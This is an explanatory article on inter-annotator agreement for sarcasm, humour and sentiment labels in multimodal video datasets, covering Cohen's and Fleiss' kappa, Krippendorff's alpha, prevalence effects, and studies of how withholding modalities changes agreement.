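# Inter-annotator agreement on sarcasm, humour and sentiment in multimodal data

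## What annotators are asked and what agreement measures

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Researchers who build datasets from human judgements report it as evidence that the labels can be trusted, but it is often low for sarcasm, humour and sentiment in video. In *Towards Multimodal Sarcasm Detection (An Obviously Perfect Paper)*, Castro, Hazarika and colleagues (2019) describe a clip of a few seconds from MUStARD, their collection of sitcom scenes, in which one character compliments another in a flat voice and with an indifferent face. If three people were asked whether the clip is sarcastic, two might say yes and one might say no.

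The clip has three modalities, or channels: the words, the sound and the picture. The words alone are a compliment, and only the voice and the face suggest anything else. Each annotator (a person who labels the data) judges whether an attribute, in this case sarcasm, is present. That judgement can depend on what the annotator is shown. *Detecting Sarcasm in Multimodal Social Platforms* (2016) studied social media posts that combine text and images. Annotators first saw only the text and were asked, "Is this text sarcastic?" Only the posts that most of them called non-sarcastic went on to a second round.

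Annotators usually work from shared guidelines, though these may give little detail. The two graduate students who labelled MUStARD first saw some easy examples of explicit sarcasm, then answered a yes/no question about each video, and could play the preceding dialogue. Scott, Züfle and Niehues (2025) print the full instructions for *MuSaG*, a dataset of statements from German satirical television. Annotators were to play each statement once and decide immediately. If unsure, they had to pick the more likely answer and could note their doubt in a comments column. The instructions do not define sarcasm. An agreement statistic computed on such labels does not distinguish a reluctant "yes" from a confident one.

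Sarcasm and humour labels are usually yes/no. In *Multi-modal Sarcasm Detection and Humor Classification in Code-mixed Conversations* (2021), which introduced the MaSaC dataset, three annotators labelled more than 15,000 utterances from an Indian sitcom for both sarcasm and humour. According to *Cross-Attention is Not Enough* (2023), the humour dataset UR-FUNNY instead takes its labels from transcripts of TED talks, where a line counts as humorous if the transcript marks laughter after it. These labels involve no annotators to compare.

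Annotators rate sentiment on a graded scale. In *MOSI*, Zadeh, Zellers and colleagues (2016) asked online workers to rate the speaker's sentiment, not their own, in short opinion clips from YouTube. The scale had seven points, from −3 (strongly negative) through 0 (neutral) to +3 (strongly positive), and workers could also choose "uncertain". This scale is still in use. *Divide and Conquer* (2026) tests models on it and on Chinese clips rated from −1 to +1.

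Most projects then reduce the answers to a gold label, the single label per clip against which researchers score models. MuSaG and MaSaC take a majority vote among three annotators. In MUStARD, a third annotator watched the disputed clips again and decided. MOSI averages five ratings. A majority vote labels the flat compliment "sarcastic", the same gold label a clip gets when all three annotators say yes. In MuSaG, the vote was unanimous for 155 of the 214 statements and split two to one for the other 59.

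### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement means that, in the collected labels, annotators gave the same clip the same label. Reliability means that other annotators following the same guideline would produce much the same labels. Validity means that the label correctly describes the clip.

Agreement is evidence of reliability only under certain conditions. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, requires annotators to work independently, to use only the same written instructions, and to be ordinary enough that others could replace them. If they know each other well or discuss how to read the instructions, agreement rises without making the labelling more reproducible. MUStARD's two annotators agreed poorly in the first round, then discussed their differences on 20 videos and labelled again, and agreement improved somewhat. They may have understood the task better by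 then, but they may also have picked up each other's habits, which a new pair of annotators would not share.

Inferring validity from reliability is harder. The speaker of the compliment could have meant it and always talk in that voice. If three annotators who have never met this person all label it "sarcastic", and three more do the same, agreement is perfect and the labelling looks reliable. But if the attribute is what the speaker intended, all six are wrong. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity, and give the example of two witnesses who share a prejudice and are both mistaken about what happened.

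Whether the annotators can all be wrong depends on what the label means. If "sarcastic" means "a typical viewer would hear this as sarcastic", the six annotators' judgements are the evidence, and they can hardly all be wrong. MOSI's instruction to rate the speaker's state suggests that its labels describe the speaker rather than viewers' impressions. MUStARD's question is only whether the video contains sarcasm, which is compatible with either meaning. Checking labels for accuracy requires a trusted standard, and Krippendorff notes that one is rarely available, so researchers rely on reproducibility instead and measure agreement.

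### Two annotators, one table

With two annotators and a yes/no question, everything fits in a two-by-two table. Here is an invented example with 100 clips:

| | B: sarcastic | B: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: sarcastic** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **A: not sarcastic** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The two annotators agree on the 40 clips that both call sarcastic and the 40 that neither does. Raw agreement is the share of annotator pairs, across all clips, that gave the same label. With two annotators, each clip has one pair, so raw agreement is (40 + 40) / 100 = 0.80. This figure combines the two kinds of match, which positive and negative agreement measure separately. With three annotators, each clip has three pairs. On the flat compliment, only the two annotators who said yes agree, so one third of that clip's pairs match.

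Raw agreement is easy to understand but hard to compare between studies, because some agreement happens by chance, and more of it when there are fewer possible answers. Two people who choose at random, with every answer equally likely, would agree half the time on a yes/no question and a third of the time on a question with three answers.

Chance agreement also depends on how common the attribute is. Prevalence is the share of items, or of labels given, in which the attribute is marked present. Artstein and Poesio borrow an example in which 95% of items belong to one category and 5% to the other. Two annotators who label at random in those proportions will both choose the common label on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of items and the rare one on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. They agree on 90.5% of items without looking at any of them, so a real pair who agreed on 90% would be doing slightly worse than chance.

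Chance-corrected coefficients therefore subtract a baseline. The general form is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The numerator is the observed agreement beyond the baseline, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond it. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the baseline, and a negative value means annotators agreed less often than the baseline predicts.

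Cohen's kappa is the version for two annotators in which expected agreement is calculated from each annotator's own label frequencies. In the table above, A and B each label half the clips "sarcastic". If their answers were independent, both would say "sarcastic" on 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of clips and both would say "not sarcastic" on another 25%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the pair achieved 60% of the possible agreement above the baseline.

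Two sarcasm datasets illustrate how much the baseline can matter. For *Yor-Sarc* (2026), a text dataset in an African language, the best pair of annotators agreed on 93.81% of 436 items, with a kappa of 0.874. In MUStARD's first batch, 5,884 utterances from *The Big Bang Theory*, both annotators called 98% of the utterances non-sarcastic, so their raw agreement was at least 98%. This was higher than the Yor-Sarc pair's, but kappa was only 0.146.

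The published figures allow a rough estimate of the baselines (own calculation, which takes the 98% as exact and assumes that the two annotators used "sarcastic" equally often). The baseline was about 51% for Yor-Sarc, close to a coin toss, and about 97.9% for MUStARD, where raw agreement was about 98.2%. The MUStARD figures correspond to roughly ten utterances that both annotators called sarcastic and a little over a hundred on which they disagreed. These estimates hardly change if one annotator made all the extra "sarcastic" calls.

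Artstein and Poesio think the low kappa is justified despite the high raw agreement, a combination that some authors call a paradox. They argue that reliability is the ability to tell categories apart, and that when one category is rare, the only real test is whether annotators find the same rare items. They show that when two annotators use a rare category equally often, kappa is close to the share of items one annotator put in that category that the other put there too. In MUStARD's first batch, the two students agreed on almost every item, but only about one in six of the items that one labelled sarcastic were also labelled sarcastic by the other.

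Prevalence also depends on where the clips come from, so kappas from different batches are hard to compare. MUStARD's kappa rose to 0.233 after the discussion of 20 videos. It reached 0.588 on a second batch of 624 videos from other shows, some of which the researchers had found by searching for sarcastic clips. The annotators had more practice by then, but the second batch very likely also contained a larger share of sarcasm, and we can't separate the two effects using the kappas alone. Across all the labelled videos, 345 of 6,365 were labelled sarcastic, about 5%. The released dataset is half sarcastic because Castro and colleagues kept all 345 and drew an equal number from the rest. The published kappas measure agreement before that selection.

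### Pi, Fleiss' kappa and alpha

Other common coefficients differ mainly in the baseline. Scott's pi computes expected agreement from the two annotators' pooled label frequencies, whereas Cohen's kappa uses each annotator's own. Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends pi to three or more annotators by counting agreeing pairs. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines Krippendorff's alpha as one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales on which some disagreements are larger than others.

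MuSaG's published counts are enough to recalculate its Fleiss' kappa, assuming three labels per statement (own calculation). Each of the 155 unanimous statements has an agreement of 1 and each of the 59 split ones has 1/3, so raw agreement is 0.816. Of the 642 labels, 371 (57.8%) were "sarcastic", so expected agreement is 0.578² + 0.422² = 0.512. Kappa is therefore (0.816 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.623, which matches the value Scott and colleagues report.

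Researchers disagree about which baseline is right. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, reject Cohen's kappa for reliability work. If one annotator says "sarcastic" far more readily than the other, that systematic disagreement should count against the labelling, but kappa calculates its baseline from each annotator's own label frequencies, which lowers the baseline and raises the score. Artstein and Poesio agree that pi or alpha is better suited to questions of reproducibility, but add that the choice seldom changes much in practice. In their two-by-two example, where one annotator uses the first label 30 times in 100 and the other 40, pi is 0.341 and kappa is 0.348. Many papers also report "kappa" without saying which version they used.

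### How high is high enough

Researchers usually describe an agreement coefficient with a word, most often from the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977: slight (up to 0.2), fair (up to 0.4), moderate (up to 0.6), substantial (up to 0.8) and almost perfect (above 0.8). Scott and colleagues use this scale to describe 0.623 as substantial. But papers don't all assign the same ranges to these words. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025) defines "almost perfect" as anything over 0.6 and "substantial" as 0.4 to 0.6, yet describes its own result of 0.68 as substantial, which fits Landis and Koch's scale but not the one it gives.

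The other custom comes from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts. It uses 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability and 0.667 (often rounded to 0.67) as the minimum for tentative conclusions. MuSaG's "substantial" 0.623 is below both thresholds, while MOSI's alpha of 0.77 would support tentative conclusions. MaSaC's average kappa is above the minimum for sarcasm (0.681) and below it for humour (0.654), but it would be odd to trust one set of labels and discard the other over a gap of 0.027.

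Neither threshold has much support. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, trace the 0.8 to a 1980 remark by Krippendorff about content analysis, where correlations between two hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant if reliability was any lower. Training or scoring a model uses labels differently, and Reidsma and Carletta conclude that no single threshold can hold across uses. Krippendorff himself later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard", while *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures, reports the criticism that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks.

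Sampling error also makes it harder to tell whether a dataset meets a threshold. Hayes and Krippendorff give an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles and alpha was 0.76. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.71 to 0.81, so alpha is almost certainly above 0.70 and probably, though not certainly, below 0.80. Many dataset papers report only a single agreement figure. That figure is more useful alongside the raw agreement and the label prevalence, since a kappa of 0.6 can come from 80% raw agreement on a balanced set of clips or from well over 95% on a set where sarcasm is rare.

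## Why people disagree about sarcasm, humour and sentiment in video

To recognise the flat compliment from MUStARD as sarcastic, an annotator has to compare the words with the voice and the face. Such a judgement has high synergy, meaning that no single modality is enough to make it. People might agree less on high-synergy judgements because they have more to combine and more ways of combining it. They could also agree more, because someone who only reads the compliment has to guess at the tone, and people guess differently.

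The most direct test would sort clips by how much synergy the judgement requires and compare agreement between the groups. Apart from the 2023 Carnegie Mellon study discussed in the next section, the experiments on sarcasm, emotion and laughter use a simpler test, comparing how well annotators agree on the same clips with and without a modality.

### Sarcasm

For MuSaG, Scott and colleagues had twelve annotators, eleven of them native German speakers, judge some statements with sound and picture and others from the transcript, the sound or the silent picture alone. No annotator judged the same statement in more than one form. Fleiss' kappa was 0.623 with sound and picture and 0.594 for the single modalities.

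That difference is too small to support either expectation. With 214 statements, the 95% interval around 0.623 is roughly 0.54 to 0.71 (own calculation, treating the statements as a random sample and the chance baseline as fixed).

The 0.594 also covers three conditions in which agreement probably differs a lot. For the 155 statements on which the sound-and-picture vote was unanimous, Scott and colleagues list kappas of 0.53 for the transcript, 0.68 for the sound and 0.31 for the silent picture. These appear to measure agreement among the annotators within each condition, because the transcript figure would be about 0.72 if they measured agreement with the unanimous label (own calculation from the published precision and recall).

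On that interpretation, people agree more on sarcasm when they hear a statement than when they read it. The recording contains the same words, so it mainly adds tone of voice. People agree little when they see only the silent video. We can't compare the combined condition with the others, because these 155 statements were selected for perfect agreement in it.

In *ProSarc*, Singh, Sood and colleagues (2026) present a model that detects sarcasm from sound alone. They took the 50 sitcom clips on which the model was least certain, all with a confidence within 0.07 of the decision threshold, and asked two people to label them from the sound. One called 33 clips sarcastic and the other 27. The two labels matched on 34 of the 50 clips, and Cohen's kappa was 0.34. Because the researchers chose these clips for their difficulty, the kappa does not measure how well two listeners agree on ordinary sitcom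 dialogue.

Singh and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 among the two listeners and the model. It fell to 0.16 when they added a third person, who had watched the full video. They conclude that people who see the video perceive sarcasm differently, and that withholding a modality limits how much annotators can agree.

The third person instead had to mark where the sarcasm in each clip began, peaked and ended, and found sarcasm in all 50 clips. Half the clips in the two source datasets are labelled "not sarcastic", so unless the 50 were a very unusual selection, the task probably encouraged the viewer to find sarcasm.

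Alpha would also have fallen to 0.16 if someone had answered "sarcastic" 50 times without watching anything. The published label counts and pairwise agreement rates reproduce both alphas (own calculation). Raw agreement hardly changes, from 70.7% to 69.3%, but the share of "sarcastic" labels rises from 68% to 76%, which lowers the disagreement expected by chance from 0.44 to 0.37. Alpha measures observed disagreement relative to chance, so it falls even though observed disagreement is nearly the same.

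In the same study, both listeners labelled 12 clips "not sarcastic" that the viewer found sarcastic. The viewer's notes on these clips mention pursed lips and a polite smile. If the viewer was right, the listeners agreed because neither could see these expressions. Removing a modality can therefore raise agreement by giving annotators the same wrong impression.

### Sentiment and emotion

Du, Labat and colleagues at Ghent University separated the modalities more systematically in *Unimodalities Count as Perspectives in Multimodal Emotion Annotation* (2023). Three students labelled 94 clips from YouTube reviews, each about ten seconds long, in four versions: the transcript, the sound, the silent video and all three together. The researchers shuffled the versions so that some time passed before a student got the same clip again. The students rated how negative or positive the emotion was (its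 valence) on a five-point scale, which is close to a sentiment rating.

In *UniC*, Du, Labat and colleagues then expanded the collection to 965 clips and cut the emotion labels from 26 to seven. All three students labelled part of the collection, which let the researchers measure agreement again. The values below are Fleiss' kappa.

| | Transcript | Sound | Silent picture | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
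| Valence, pilot | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Valence, UniC | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Seven emotions, UniC | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

In every row, the students agreed most when they had only the transcript. They could have kept that level of agreement in the full version by judging by the words alone, but apparently the voice and the face led different students to different judgements.

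The design favours the transcript, though. Du and colleagues cut the clips at subtitle boundaries, so a clip may contain a complete remark but only part of a facial expression. They also ranked candidate videos by running a sentiment classifier over the subtitles, which made them more likely to include reviewers who put their feelings into words than those who said "fine" in a disgusted voice. In the sound condition, the students were told to ignore the words as far as possible, but Du and colleagues concede that nobody can do this fully.

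The order is not completely stable either. After a joint training session, the students relabelled 30 of the pilot clips. The full version then had the highest kappa for the original 26 emotion labels, at 0.325 against 0.279 for the transcript. It also scored higher on a three-point sentiment scale (0.736 against 0.648) when Du and colleagues used a version of alpha that counts a "negative"/"positive" disagreement as larger than a "negative"/"neutral" one. Thirty clips are too few to overturn the results in the table, but these scores are a reason not to treat "text is easiest" as a general rule.

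### Laughter

The clearest experiment concerns laughter, which often serves as a sign of humour and sentiment. Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Annotation Modality on Label Quality and Model Performance*, recorded people talking at a business networking event in Delft, with individual microphones and raised cameras. They picked out 459 segments that seemed to contain laughter and added 200 segments of speech that seemed to contain none. 48 crowdworkers judged the segments from the audio, the silent video or both. Each worker judged segments in all three conditions but never the same segment twice, and two workers judged each segment in each condition.

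Annotators agreed much more on whether the person laughed when they could hear the sound. The average Cohen's kappa between two annotators was about 0.8 with sound, whether or not they also saw the picture, and 0.550 with silent video.

Annotators who watched without sound also agreed more with each other than with annotators who could hear; kappa between the silent condition and the other two was only 0.396 to 0.424. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues infer that those without sound missed the same laughs. If they had simply been guessing more, their errors would have been unrelated, and they should have agreed with each other even less than with the better-informed group. False alarms were rare in every condition, but annotators without sound missed many laughs, mostly quiet ones with little visible movement. The gap between them and the annotators who could hear narrowed for the most intense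 laughs but did not close. As with the two ProSarc listeners, some of their agreement came from missing the same things.

Annotators disagreed more about intensity, which they rated from 1 to 7. Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.66 within each of the two conditions with sound and between them, but 0.237 between sound alone and silent video. Annotators who only heard the laugh may have rated how loud it was, while those who only saw it may have rated how much the person moved.

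The video in these recordings was at a disadvantage because people standing in a crowd often hide each other's faces. Vargas-Quiros and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with close-up recordings of faces, in which adding video to noisy audio made laughter easier to detect.

### When another modality helps

How much an added modality affects agreement depends on the label and on what annotators already have. Adding sound to silent video raises agreement on laughter, and probably on sarcasm too. Adding video to clear sound does little for agreement on laughter. The published figures don't show whether it helps with sarcasm, because the agreement of 0.68 for sound alone covers the 155 easier statements, while the 0.623 for sound and video covers all 214.

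For sentiment and emotion in the Ghent clips, adding the voice and face to the words mostly lowered agreement. This contrasts with sarcasm, likely because reviewers tend to state their opinion, so a reader can judge most of it from the words, and the voice and face complicate that judgement. Sarcastic words can be misleading, and a reader without the voice lacks the cue that would show what the speaker means.

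None of these experiments varied the modality for humour, so they did not directly test whether people agree less about humour when judging it requires several modalities. There is some evidence of this effect for emotion, but little for sarcasm.

### Where the disagreement comes from

One possible source of disagreement is conflict between the modalities. In a UniC clip, a reviewer says "so much fun", and the annotator labelled both the transcript and the sound as joy. In the silent video, the reviewer lowers their eyebrows and glowers, which the annotator labelled as disgust. The annotator also chose disgust for the full clip, but another annotator could reasonably have chosen joy.

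Conflicts like this are common. In the Ghent pilot, three students each labelled the valence of four versions of 94 clips, producing 282 sets of labels. Only about a quarter of the sets had the same valence across all four versions, and Du and colleagues classed 67 as strongly inconsistent. Negative emotion was more frequent among those 67 (42%) than overall (25%), perhaps because people are less willing to show it openly in every modality.

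In 33 of the 67, the student's emotion label for the full clip matched none of their labels for the separate modalities. These look like cases of synergy, although a student choosing from 26 labels could pick "joy" one time and "enthusiasm" the next without changing their mind. The counts also describe conflict within one student's answers. Du and colleagues report agreement between students only for the clips as a whole, so we don't know whether students disagreed more on the conflicting clips.

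When cues conflict, an annotator's label depends on which one they trust, so someone who trusts the words takes the flat compliment as a compliment, while someone who trusts the voice hears sarcasm. A regression on the pilot labels indicates that the transcript counted most. One extra point of valence in the transcript label went with 0.38 more points in the label for the full clip, against 0.28 for the sound and 0.23 for the silent picture. But the transcript label was closest to the full-clip label for only two of the three students, and for the third it was the sound label. Three people are too few to show how common such differences are, but their labels do show how annotators can disagree even when none of them has missed a cue.

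The effect of missing context on disagreement is harder to establish. Some of the ProSarc viewer's notes refer to how a particular sitcom character usually behaves, which an annotator new to the series couldn't know. The 12 clips in which both listeners missed the sarcasm were also shorter than the rest, 4.8 seconds on average against 6.9, so the listeners had less evidence to judge from. Neither observation isolates the effect of context, which would require giving the preceding dialogue to one group of people and withholding it from another. Scott and colleagues varied the amount of context, but only for AI models.

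Context also includes background knowledge. For *Towards Multimodal Prediction of Spontaneous Humour* (2023), Christ, Amiriparian and colleagues collected about 11 hours of press conferences by ten German football coaches. Nine trained annotators moved a joystick while watching to indicate humour, and software recorded its position twice a second. Agreement on whether humour was present was low, with an alpha of 0.186. Christ and colleagues attribute this to jokes that were subtle or required inside knowledge of football, and to small delays in the annotators' reactions.

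Delays create disagreement partly through timing alone. If two annotators find the same joke funny, but one moves the joystick a second later at both the beginning and the end, they disagree on four readings at two readings a second. That is a lot for a three-second joke that both found funny.

Humour was also rare in this material. On average, annotators marked it less than 5% of the time. At a share of 5%, an alpha of 0.186 corresponds to raw agreement of about 92%, and when one annotator marked a half-second as humorous, another did so about 23% of the time (own calculations, assuming all annotators marked humour equally often). The nine annotators therefore agreed about most of the material, but agreed poorly on where the humour was.

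Differences in culture can't explain much of that result, because Christ and colleagues deliberately kept differences in background small. The annotators were 23 to 31 years old with similar backgrounds, and the coaches were all native German speakers from a similar culture. To test the influence of culture, people from different backgrounds would have to label the same clips.

Taste is a more plausible explanation. Agreement varied considerably from coach to coach, as would be expected if some kinds of humour divide people more than others. One annotator generally agreed less with the rest, and may have had an unusual sense of humour, known less about football or been slower with the joystick. The agreement figures can't distinguish between these possibilities, but asking annotators afterwards why they found a passage funny would help.

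### Comparing datasets

Published agreement figures vary widely, and ranking attributes or datasets by them can be misleading. The figures below come from the papers that introduced each dataset. The shares are based on published counts of gold labels, except those for MUStARD and Passau-SFCH (the collection of press conferences), which are estimates.

| Dataset | Attribute | Agreement | Annotators | Share marked present |
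|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUStARD, first batch | Sarcasm | Cohen's kappa 0.146 | 2 | About 1% |
| MUStARD, second batch | Sarcasm | Cohen's kappa 0.588 | 2 | Probably much higher |
| MuSaG | Sarcasm | Fleiss' kappa 0.623 | 3 per statement | 56% |
| MaSaC | Sarcasm | Average Cohen's kappa 0.681 | 3 | 20% |
| MaSaC | Humour | Average Cohen's kappa 0.654 | 3 | 37% |
| Passau-SFCH | Humour | Alpha 0.186 | 9 | About 5% |
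| MOSI | Sentiment | Alpha 0.77 | 5 | Seven-point scale |
| UniC, full clips | Sentiment | Fleiss' kappa 0.247 | 3 | Five-point scale |

Checking agreement figures against the original papers matters because copying can introduce errors. *CMMA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces a dataset of scenes from Chinese television series and compares its agreement with that of nine earlier datasets. It lists MaSaC's agreement as 0.65 for sarcasm and 0.68 for humour. The original MaSaC paper, *Multi-modal Sarcasm Detection and Humor Classification in Code-mixed Conversations*, reports 0.68 for sarcasm and 0.65 for humour, so the comparison appears to swap them.

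The swap affects Zhang and colleagues' claim that their dataset has the highest agreement on every task, because their kappa for sarcasm is 0.68, level with MaSaC's correct figure of 0.681. They also describe all the numbers as kappa scores, although MOSI's 0.77 is an alpha. Their table gives the emotion dataset IEMOCAP a kappa of 0.40, while Du and colleagues list it at 0.27 with nine emotion labels and 0.35 with six.

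Even correct figures can't be ranked, because they depend too much on the choice of coefficient and scale. UniC analysed the same students' answers in several ways. For sentiment in the full clips, Fleiss' kappa is 0.247 on the five-point scale. Merging "slightly positive" with "positive", and "slightly negative" with "negative", raises it to 0.395. Alpha on the original five points, with larger penalties for larger differences, is 0.504, about twice the lowest figure. MOSI's 0.77 is also an alpha on a graded scale, so comparing it with UniC's 0.247 exaggerates the gap between the two datasets.

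Prevalence can have an even larger effect. MUStARD's first batch, where sarcasm was very rare, has the lowest kappa in the table, although its raw agreement of at least 98% is well above MuSaG's 82%.

Zhang and colleagues mention their nine annotators as a point in favour of quality. Having more annotators makes the average agreement more dependable, because it no longer rests on the habits of two people. But it doesn't raise the average, and a larger group can reveal disagreements that a like-minded pair would have hidden. Preparation also differs between projects. The CMMA annotators, for example, received professional guidance and practised on 100 examples.

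Comparisons within one dataset avoid some of these problems, since the clips and the project's working methods stay the same, but they don't consistently show higher agreement for either sarcasm or humour. In MaSaC, agreement is slightly higher for sarcasm than for humour (0.681 against 0.654), even though sarcasm is the rarer label. In CMMA, it is much higher for humour (0.85 against 0.68). MaSaC comes from a single family sitcom whose characters joke much of the time. CMMA draws on eighteen series, including war dramas and crime thrillers, where a joke may be easier to distinguish from the surrounding lines.

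## The finding that agreement is lower when the attribute is absent

The claim that people agree less when an attribute is absent comes from *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a Carnegie Mellon University study, where it takes up one short paragraph. The study's main question was whether people can reliably describe how two modalities combine, which is a different task from spotting sarcasm or humour.

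Liang and colleagues drew items from five datasets. Three are video datasets: MUStARD for sarcasm, UR-FUNNY for humour, and MOSEI for sentiment. MOSEI contains some 22,000 opinion clips from YouTube, rated on the same sentiment scale as MOSI. The other two datasets, VQA 2.0 and CLEVR, pair an image with a question about it. The study treated every item as having two modalities, a picture and words, so the voice did not count as a separate modality. The annotators all had a graduate degree in a technical subject or were studying for one, and knew something about machine learning. None belonged to the authors' research groups.

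### Redundancy, uniqueness and synergy

Suppose someone posts a photo with a caption, and the question is whether the post is sarcastic. If the photo and the caption are each sarcastic, they are redundant, because either one is enough to answer. If the caption is "Lovely, another parking ticket" and the photo just shows a car, the evidence is unique to the caption. *MMoE* (2023) illustrates synergy with a wintry photo and a caption about a happy spring. Neither is sarcastic alone, so the reader has to notice that they clash.

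The difference matters to people who build models. *MMoE* reports that ALBEF, an image-and-text model, detected sarcasm with an F1 score of about 89% when the modalities were redundant, but about 24% when the sarcasm depended on synergy. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms.

The formal definitions come from information theory. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Let X₁ be the picture, X₂ the words and Y the label. Partial information decomposition splits what the two modalities reveal about the label into redundancy R, the unique contributions U₁ and U₂, and synergy S:

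I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁

I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

Three equations can't determine four unknowns, so the method needs one more definition. Liang and colleagues use one that Bertschinger and colleagues proposed in 2014. It keeps the relation between each modality and the label fixed, but lets the pairing of pictures with words vary. The smallest amount of information that any such pairing could carry doesn't depend on the pairing, and synergy is whatever the real data carry beyond that amount.

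Suppose the words are positive in half the clips, the face is positive in half, the two are independent, and a clip is sarcastic exactly when they clash. Someone who has only the words or only the face can do no better than chance, but someone who has both can always tell whether the clip is sarcastic. All of the information about sarcasm, one bit per clip, is therefore synergy. In this example, people need both modalities to judge a clip "not sarcastic" just as much as to judge it "sarcastic".

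Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for real video, which is why the researchers turned to human judgement.

### Three ways of asking

Liang and colleagues compared three annotation schemes, with three annotators per task.

In the most conventional scheme, annotators gave separate labels for the attribute based on the picture alone with the sound muted, the words alone, and both together. They rated sarcasm and humour from 0 to 3 and sentiment from −3 to +3, and typed answers to the questions about images.

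In the relabelling scheme, each annotator first labelled the item from one modality, then saw both and said whether their answer changed. One group started with the picture and another with the words. This measures how adding the second modality affects the same person's label.

For the direct ratings, annotators judged how the two modalities combined rather than the attribute itself. They saw both modalities and rated redundancy, each modality's uniqueness, and synergy from 0 (none at all) to 5 (a large extent). For synergy, they rated how far the two modalities together enabled a prediction that neither would have allowed alone.

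In all three schemes annotators also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions*, in its published version, gives these results for 50 items from each dataset, with agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Scheme | What annotators judged | Alpha | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate labels | Label from the picture | 0.53 | 2.96 |
| | Label from the words | 0.73 | 2.17 |
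| | Label from both | 0.72 | 4.68 |
| Relabelling | Label from the picture | 0.44 | 2.19 |
| | Label after adding the words | 0.69 | 4.31 |
| | Label from the words | 0.52 | 2.33 |
| | Label after adding the picture | 0.70 | 4.53 |
| Direct ratings | Redundancy | 0.43 | 4.51 |
| | Uniqueness, first modality | 0.47 | 4.38 |
| | Uniqueness, second modality | 0.54 | 4.46 |
| | Synergy | 0.49 | 4.48 |

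In the relabelling scheme, a second modality raised agreement considerably. This increase doesn't carry over to sarcasm or humour, because the averages include the two question-answering datasets, where one modality is nearly useless. A question about an image can't be answered without the image, and annotators rated their confidence in such cases below 0.5 out of 5.

The paper concludes that relabelling yields higher agreement and confidence than separate labels, but the table contradicts this. With both modalities available, relabelling has slightly lower alphas (0.69 and 0.70 against 0.72) and slightly lower confidence. Its alphas are also lower with one modality.

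Annotators were confident in their direct ratings of how the picture and the words combine, with an average confidence above 4.3 on every question, but they agreed least on these ratings. All four alphas are below 0.667, the minimum that content analysts require even for tentative conclusions.

### Agreement within single datasets

Agreement differed greatly between datasets. With separate labels, the alphas for sentiment in MOSEI were 0.75 from the picture, 0.60 from the words and 0.65 from both. For sarcasm in MUStARD, they were −0.21, 0.04 and 0.17. Even with both modalities, annotators agreed on the degree of sarcasm only slightly more than expected by chance. The two students who originally labelled MUStARD agreed more on their second batch, but they answered a yes/no question instead of grading sarcasm from 0 to 3.

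The direct ratings did worse still. Liang and colleagues list these alphas for the video datasets:

| Dataset | Uniqueness of the words | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| MOSEI | −0.09 | −0.07 |
| UR-FUNNY | −0.14 | −0.03 |
| MUStARD | −0.08 | −0.04 |

All six values are slightly below zero, so annotators agreed no better than chance. But the overall alpha for synergy was 0.49, partly because annotators agreed that the image questions needed both modalities (average synergy 4.97 for VQA 2.0 and 4.76 for CLEVR) and that the opinion clips mostly did not (1.51).

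Liang and colleagues suspect that annotators confused uniqueness with synergy. One annotator may feel that the words alone made a remark sarcastic, while another feels that the words became sarcastic only in combination with the speaker's face. Both would agree that the clip is sarcastic but rate uniqueness and synergy very differently.

The single-dataset figures probably come from only ten clips each. Another version of the paper, evidently an earlier one, describes 10 clips per dataset, where the published version has 50. Its direct ratings had alphas between 0.68 and 0.72, far above the published 0.43 to 0.54. But the separate-label alphas for MOSEI and MUStARD and the relabelling alphas for MOSEI, ten figures in all, are identical in the two versions to the second decimal. If they had been recalculated on five times as many clips, at least one would very probably have changed, given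 how much the overall results did.

### The finding

Liang and colleagues then divided the videos by whether they show the attribute. They report that agreement was generally higher when the attribute was present, and give figures only for the synergy ratings, where alpha was 0.13 on videos with the attribute and −0.10 on videos without it.

Both values are low, and they measure agreement on how the modalities combine, not on whether a clip is sarcastic or funny. According to the paper, annotators saw the correct label while rating, although its sample screen shows only the two modalities. Annotators who saw the label did not have to judge sarcasm themselves, but if it was not shown, some of the disagreement about synergy may have come from disagreement about the attribute.

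The paper's explanation is that an attribute is clearer when it is present. With a sarcastic clip, annotators can recognise synergy because they can tell that neither the words nor the picture alone suggests sarcasm, but the two together do. The paper does not go through the same steps for a clip without sarcasm, but doing so makes the explanation more plausible.

Two annotators could give different ratings when a character says "Dinner's at seven" with an ordinary expression. One might reason that the words, the face and the combination all suggest no sarcasm, and so rate redundancy 5 and synergy 0 because the three predictions are the same. The other might reason that the words could have been sarcastic if the face had been mocking, so that only seeing both settled it, and rate synergy 5. Both answers fit the wording of the question, and the invented example of clashing words and faces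 gives the second answer some formal support.

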